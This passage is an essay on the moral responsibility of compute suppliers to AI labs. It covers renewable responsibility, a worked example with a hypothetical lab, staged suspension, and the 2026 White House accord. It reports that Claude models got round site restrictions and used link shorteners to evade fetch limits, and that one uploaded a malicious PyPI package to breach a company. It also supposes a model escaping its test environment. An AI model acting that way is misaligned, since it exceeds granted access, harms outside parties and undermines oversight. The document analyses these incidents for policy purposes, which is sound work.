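A cloud provider clearly goes on contributing, because it supplies working chips every hour. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, point out that it can also restrict access at any stage. Stopping may be expensive for a provider that owns shares in the lab or has borrowed to build its data centre. The argument that continuing suppliers bear more responsibility is weakest when it relies on what they know about their customers. A provider knows how much compute each customer uses, but heavy use is not a sign of recklessness.

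A chip vendor whose engineers work on the lab's programs is in nearly the opposite position. Its engineers may hear informally about a failed safety test. The vendor can easily move them to another customer, but the programs they have already improved will stay fast, so the supplier that knows the most about the lab can prevent the least by leaving. Sometimes one company is both the cloud provider and the chip vendor, and then it can't claim that its cloud business didn't know what its engineers knew.

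The argument hardly applies to a vendor that only issues updates. The vendor sends the same driver to thousands of customers and learns almost nothing about any of them. Withholding updates would not stop the chips from working, but it could leave security holes that make a dangerous model easier to steal, which might harm other people. Such a vendor is barely more responsible than a one-off seller, unless it writes an update specifically for the lab's risky project.

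### One lab and its suppliers

A hypothetical AI lab uses 20,000 chips. It bought half of them two years ago and began renting the other half the same day, from a provider that can end the contract on 30 days' notice. A third company's engineers arrived a year ago and made the lab's programs run 25 percent faster, so its 20,000 chips now do as much work as 25,000 would have done before. The lab uses 12,000 of its chips to train new models and 8,000 to serve its users.

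Then it emerges that the lab's newest model broke out of its test environment several times and attacked other companies' computers. Managers knew for three months and kept training a stronger model without fixing the problem. That looks reckless, so premise 4 is true.

The table measures work in chip-days, the amount of work an untuned chip does in a day. In six months, the lab plans to replace all its programs for training models and serving users. If the engineers leave now, the new programs will run at the untuned speed.

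| Supplier | What the lab would have lost without it over the past two years | What it will add over the next year if it carries on | What it can prevent by leaving now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip seller | 8.2 million chip-days | Nothing | Nothing |
| Cloud provider | 8.2 million | 4.6 million | 4.2 million, after 30 days' notice |
| Engineers | 1.8 million | 0.9 million | 0.9 million |

(These figures overlap, because the engineers' work is useless without chips, so they don't add up to a total.)

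Until the failure came to light, the chip seller and the cloud provider had contributed equally. If they also knew the same things, they were equally responsible. Over the next year, the chips the lab bought will do as much work as the ones it rents. But the seller made its only decision two years ago, before anyone could have known about the failure. If the lab orders another 5,000 chips next month, the seller will have to decide again, this time knowing about the failure, and its position will be much more like the provider's.

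The provider could prevent 46 percent of the lab's computing over the next year, and the engineers could prevent 10 percent. If the lab finds replacement chips after 90 days, the provider could prevent only 8 percent, though the lab would still go without half its chips for two months.

Leaving may cost the provider less than one would expect. At a hypothetical price of $2.50 per chip per hour, it would lose $18 million in rent for each month the chips go unused. While compute is scarce, it could probably find another customer within weeks.

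Even if the provider gives notice today, it will also supply about 375,000 chip-days during the notice period. It is less to blame for these because it agreed to the notice period before it had any reason to suspect the lab.

### When the harm may never happen

Saudi jets had already bombed civilians in Yemen when BAE renewed its contracts, whereas the harms people fear most from AI labs, such as a model escaping control or helping someone make a biological weapon, are mostly possibilities. This doesn't by itself excuse the labs' suppliers. An airline that knowingly flies planes with cracked wings wrongs its passengers even if they all land safely, and a company that knowingly keeps fuelling those planes contributes to that wrong.

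But it is much harder to know how serious the wrong is. Anyone who followed the war could see alleged violations accumulate, whereas an AI lab may have no disasters on its record whether or not it is careful. Suppose stopping a training run would avert a 1-in-10,000 chance of an accident that kills 100,000 people. On average, stopping saves ten lives. If the chance is really one in a million, it saves a tenth of a life, and the users who lose a useful service may have the stronger complaint. Competent people could disagree about which probability is right, and a cloud provider couldn't settle the question from its own records.

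Suppliers of AI labs also have a reason to be patient, because any harm would come later. A company that spent three months pressing an air force to change its targets would be helping with more raids all that time. If a supplier spends three months questioning a lab, it may only be adding to a risk that is not yet large, and the lab may use the time to fix the fault. Time spent on persuasion therefore does less harm here than in a war, as long as nothing irreversible happens in the meantime.

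### When one training run is enough

Training a model may well be irreversible, because the lab can copy the finished model for almost nothing and run a few copies on its own chips. A supplier worried about that model therefore has to act before training ends.

Suppose the invented lab is 21 days from finishing its stronger model when the failure comes to light. If the provider gives 30 days' notice, the run finishes first and the notice prevents none of it. If the provider can suspend service immediately, the delay depends mainly on what the lab cares about. A lab that shuts down its service to users can put all 10,000 of its own chips into the run:

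21 days × 12,000 ÷ 10,000 ≈ 25 days

The model is then just four days late. If the lab keeps 8,000 chips for its users, it has only 2,000 left for training:

21 days × 12,000 ÷ 2,000 = 126 days

The model is then 15 weeks late, which may give someone enough time to investigate. A provider that gave notice on the first day of a 90-day run could delay this second kind of lab by about 300 days.

When a contract expires may matter less than when a large training run begins. A cloud provider will often know roughly when a run will begin, because the lab has to reserve the chips. If the provider lets the run begin under a contract that doesn't allow it to interrupt the run, its contribution is much like a one-off sale. It decided in advance, with what it knew then, and is hardly more responsible for that run than a company that sold the lab chips.

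### What should Anthropic's October report have triggered?

A real example of information arriving in the middle of a contract is Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October. During tests and internal use, Claude models had done four kinds of things they should not have done:

- They exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
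- They submitted a sensitive form on a real website.
- They got round a restriction to reach data behind an access token or a fee.
- They used link-shortening services to evade limits on their tool for fetching web pages.

Federal, state and local agencies in the United States ran some of the websites. Anthropic said the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact. It notified the agencies, briefed the White House and cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

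Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than four it disclosed in July and September. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In the case that worries Anthropic most, according to SecurityWeek, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public software library. Fifteen outside parties installed it, and the model used it to get into a security company's systems.

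One of these incidents happened in January 2026, but Anthropic did not find it until August, after an earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts of the models' work had missed it. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as bad. The lab took seven months to find the incident in its own files, so a cloud provider working from billing records had very little chance of finding it sooner. Suppliers' knowledge of such failures depends on how hard the lab looks and how much it publishes.

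The evidence is mixed on whether premise 4 is true of Anthropic. It is worrying that Mythos 5 still took offensive actions when Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation. But the company also found that its models never tried to hide what they had done, never went beyond the exercise they had been given and sometimes tried to stop.

Anthropic's response does not look like that of a reckless company. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company temporarily paused some training and some cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new program that detects attempts to escape a test environment, blocks them, ends the task and alerts a person. METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models, is also investigating, with wide access to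 transcripts and staff. Much of this is Anthropic's own account, so METR's findings will be an important outside check.

On this evidence, the October report gave suppliers a reason to review what they were supplying to Anthropic, but no good reason to cut the company off.

Publishing such a report says surprisingly little about whether a lab is reckless. Suppose that one lab in ten is reckless, and that labs publish incidents like these 60 percent of the time if they are careful and 30 percent if they are reckless. If both kinds have equally many incidents, the chance that a lab is reckless falls to about 5 percent once it has published:

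(0.1 × 0.3) ÷ (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.6) ≈ 0.05

If reckless labs are twice as likely to have an incident, the chance is back at 10 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show why a supplier shouldn't treat disclosure as an admission of recklessness. If suppliers punished labs for publishing, labs would also have a reason to search and publish less, and suppliers would know less than they do now.

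The better response is to ask questions that separate a careful lab from a reckless one. In October, Anthropic's suppliers could have asked:

- Did any of the newly reported actions happen after the company changed its procedures in response to the July incidents?
- Does the program that blocks escapes also watch models during training?
- What would make the company stop a training run, and who has the authority to order it?
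- Will it tell its suppliers what METR concludes?

Suppliers could start with the risk reports that Anthropic publishes every three to six months. These reports cover misalignment, which means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that its models have severe, undetected misalignment across many situations, but only "somewhat likely" that catastrophic harm from such misalignment would be mitigated. A supplier could reasonably ask what Anthropic is doing to make mitigation more likely.

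Good answers would give a supplier grounds to continue. If Anthropic had refused to answer, or if the same kind of incident had happened again after the fixes, the case for cutting back would have been much stronger. Even then, SpaceX could not have given notice on either of its agreements until 2027.

### What renewable responsibility means in practice

If responsibility renews each time a supplier decides whether to continue, the supplier should plan for those decisions. It should review a lab when a contract comes up for extension, when the lab wants a lot more capacity, before a very large training run and after a serious incident. Each review should end in a decision that a named person signs. Otherwise the supplier can continue past several of these points without noticing that it has made a decision.

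If a review goes badly, the supplier can reduce its support in steps.

| Step | What the supplier does | What leads to it |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Asks for answers by a fixed date | A serious incident |
| Freeze | Adds no capacity and takes its engineers off the affected project | No adequate answers by that date |
| Reduce | Withdraws part of the rented capacity | An independent auditor confirms a serious fault that the lab is not fixing |
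| End | Withdraws the rest, and gives the lab time to copy its data | The lab carries on regardless |

The supplier should keep sending security fixes at every step, because a stolen model could be more dangerous than a badly run lab. It should also be willing to skip steps. If a lab is about to finish training a model that an auditor thinks could cause a catastrophe, two weeks may be too long to wait for answers.

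Reducing support is harder than the table suggests because a lab can move work between rented chips and its own. A provider might forbid the invented lab to train models on rented chips but let it keep serving users there. The lab would then move all its user traffic to the rented chips and train on the 10,000 it owns. Training would fall from 12,000 chips to 10,000, a drop of 17 percent. To halve the training, the provider would have to withdraw 6,000 chips and hope that the lab cut training rather than service to users. The provider could work out this number only if it knew how many chips the lab owned.

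A supplier will often do better to ask the lab to pause the risky run on all the lab's chips, while the supplier continues the rest of its service. Labs can do this. Anthropic paused some of its training in 2026, and Axios reports that OpenAI had paused some model work over safety concerns. The threat to withdraw capacity is then mainly a way to get the lab to take the request seriously.

Most of this has to be in the contract before anything goes wrong. A provider needs the right to receive advance notice of very large runs, see an auditor's conclusions and suspend part of the service quickly. A lab that urgently needs compute might accept these terms, but one with several eager suppliers probably would not.

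### What NVIDIA accepted in September

On 29 September 2026, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI). The other signatories came from Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Elon Musk's companies. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy the most advanced models:

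- Internal controls monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release.
- An internal team checks that these controls work.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
- An independent committee of the board oversees all this and makes sure that the company fixes what it finds.

NVIDIA develops AI models as well as selling chips, so these commitments can apply to its own models. None of the four layers covers what customers do with its chips, or what its engineers should do if they learn that a customer is reckless. NVIDIA therefore accepted duties as an AI developer but no new ones as a supplier. The same limit applies to Google and SpaceX, which also signed and which rent capacity to Anthropic. Amazon and Microsoft, which also supply Anthropic, were not among the six signatories.

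The accord creates no legal duties, although Trump called it morally binding. Officials from the administration's AI task force have since met the six companies and set a deadline for hiring auditors (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). The companies are to have auditors by 31 December, with January dates for setting control standards and for board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

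These auditors could still be useful to suppliers. A lab will not want to show the details of its safety problems to Google or SpaceX, which compete with it, but it might let its auditor tell them whether it has fixed a particular fault. The suppliers would then learn what they most need to know without seeing the lab's secrets. They could rely on the answer only to the extent that the auditor is independent of the lab, which chooses and presumably pays it.

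### Should private suppliers police AI labs?

Critics of suppliers that police their customers worry most about arbitrary power. Only a handful of companies rent out compute on the scale that a leading lab needs. If two or three of them turned against a lab, they could nearly shut it down without a trial or a vote, perhaps because an executive disliked its politics. Berger, writing about Microsoft and Unit 8200, argues that this power brings a duty not to end lawful and justified programmes, as well as to refuse abusive ones. Berger also asks where a company should draw the line, and whether Microsoft should worry about Word and Excel too if it objects to surveillance on its cloud.

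The argument from continuing contribution partly answers the worry that suppliers will abuse their power over labs. It requires a supplier only to stop helping with a wrong, so it doesn't justify punishing a lab for other things the supplier dislikes. It also applies more strongly to rented chips, which contribute a great deal to a dangerous training run, than to a word processor, which contributes almost nothing. To limit abuse further, a supplier could publish its rules, give reasons for its decisions, hear the lab's side and let someone independent settle disputed facts. A lab would still be in a weak position if its supplier ignored these safeguards, and a lawsuit might take longer than the lab could survive without chips.

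A careful supplier may also lose the business to a less careful one. Heim and colleagues think compute providers have ethical responsibilities for AI development and that there is a case for legal ones. But they say their scheme for overseeing compute depends on many countries adopting it, because AI work could otherwise move to places with weaker rules. In the invented example, a replacement after 90 days cut the effect of the provider's departure from 46 percent to 8 percent. The risk of replacement is a good reason for suppliers to agree on common questions and grounds for suspension. But large competitors that jointly refuse to serve a customer may get into trouble with competition law. Egan and Heim, who want providers to share information about risky customers, recommend that the US government explain what antitrust law allows.

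Until suppliers agree on such rules, the risk of losing business affects how much a supplier can achieve more than how much blame it bears. A provider that leaves a reckless lab no longer contributes to what the lab does, even if a rival takes over. But if the evidence of recklessness is doubtful and the rival would ask no questions, the provider may do more good by staying and questioning the lab.

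Suppliers can also have conflicts of interest. A supplier that competes with a lab has a reason to suspend it too readily. SpaceX, for example, trains its own model in one of the data centres it rents to Anthropic. Owning part of a lab gives a supplier a reason never to suspend it. Google competes with Anthropic and has also invested in it, so outsiders could suspect its motives whatever it did. An independent auditor would help with both kinds of conflict. A supplier that suspends a competitor could also promise not to use the freed chips for its own models, so that it would gain less from acting in bad faith.

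Relying on suppliers to police AI labs would also be unfair, because they can only police labs that depend on them. Google trains its Gemini models on its own chips in its own data centres, so such a system would constrain Anthropic but not Google. Heim and colleagues want their rules to cover companies that supply their own compute, but only a government could enforce that.

This leads to the view that governments should decide, because they can hear evidence, make the same rules for everyone and answer to voters. Heim and colleagues mostly want providers to enforce rules that governments have written, much as airlines must refuse passengers who break specified security rules. Their proposal built on an order by President Biden that would have made providers report some foreign customers, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

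The present administration has largely handed the task back to the companies. Robles's *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026) reports that, at the signing of the accord, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) sums up part of the message to the companies as "police yourselves". The government still keeps some role. Trump plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), and IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that Anthropic's disclosure prompted a White House directive to AI firms to secure their systems.

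A supplier has more reason to defer to a government about an AI lab than Microsoft had about Unit 8200. Berger doubts that governments and courts will restrain their own security agencies, and Unit 8200 was part of the government that would have had to restrain it. Most AI labs are private companies, which a government can investigate with less embarrassment. But if no official has looked at a lab's conduct, the supplier has no decision to defer to. Like an arms company with a licence that nobody has reviewed for years, it still has to decide whether to renew the contract. It could at least write into its next contract that it will suspend service if a regulator or an agreed auditor finds the lab reckless. That would leave the judgement to someone with better evidence and fewer conflicts of interest, and the lab would know the terms before it signed.
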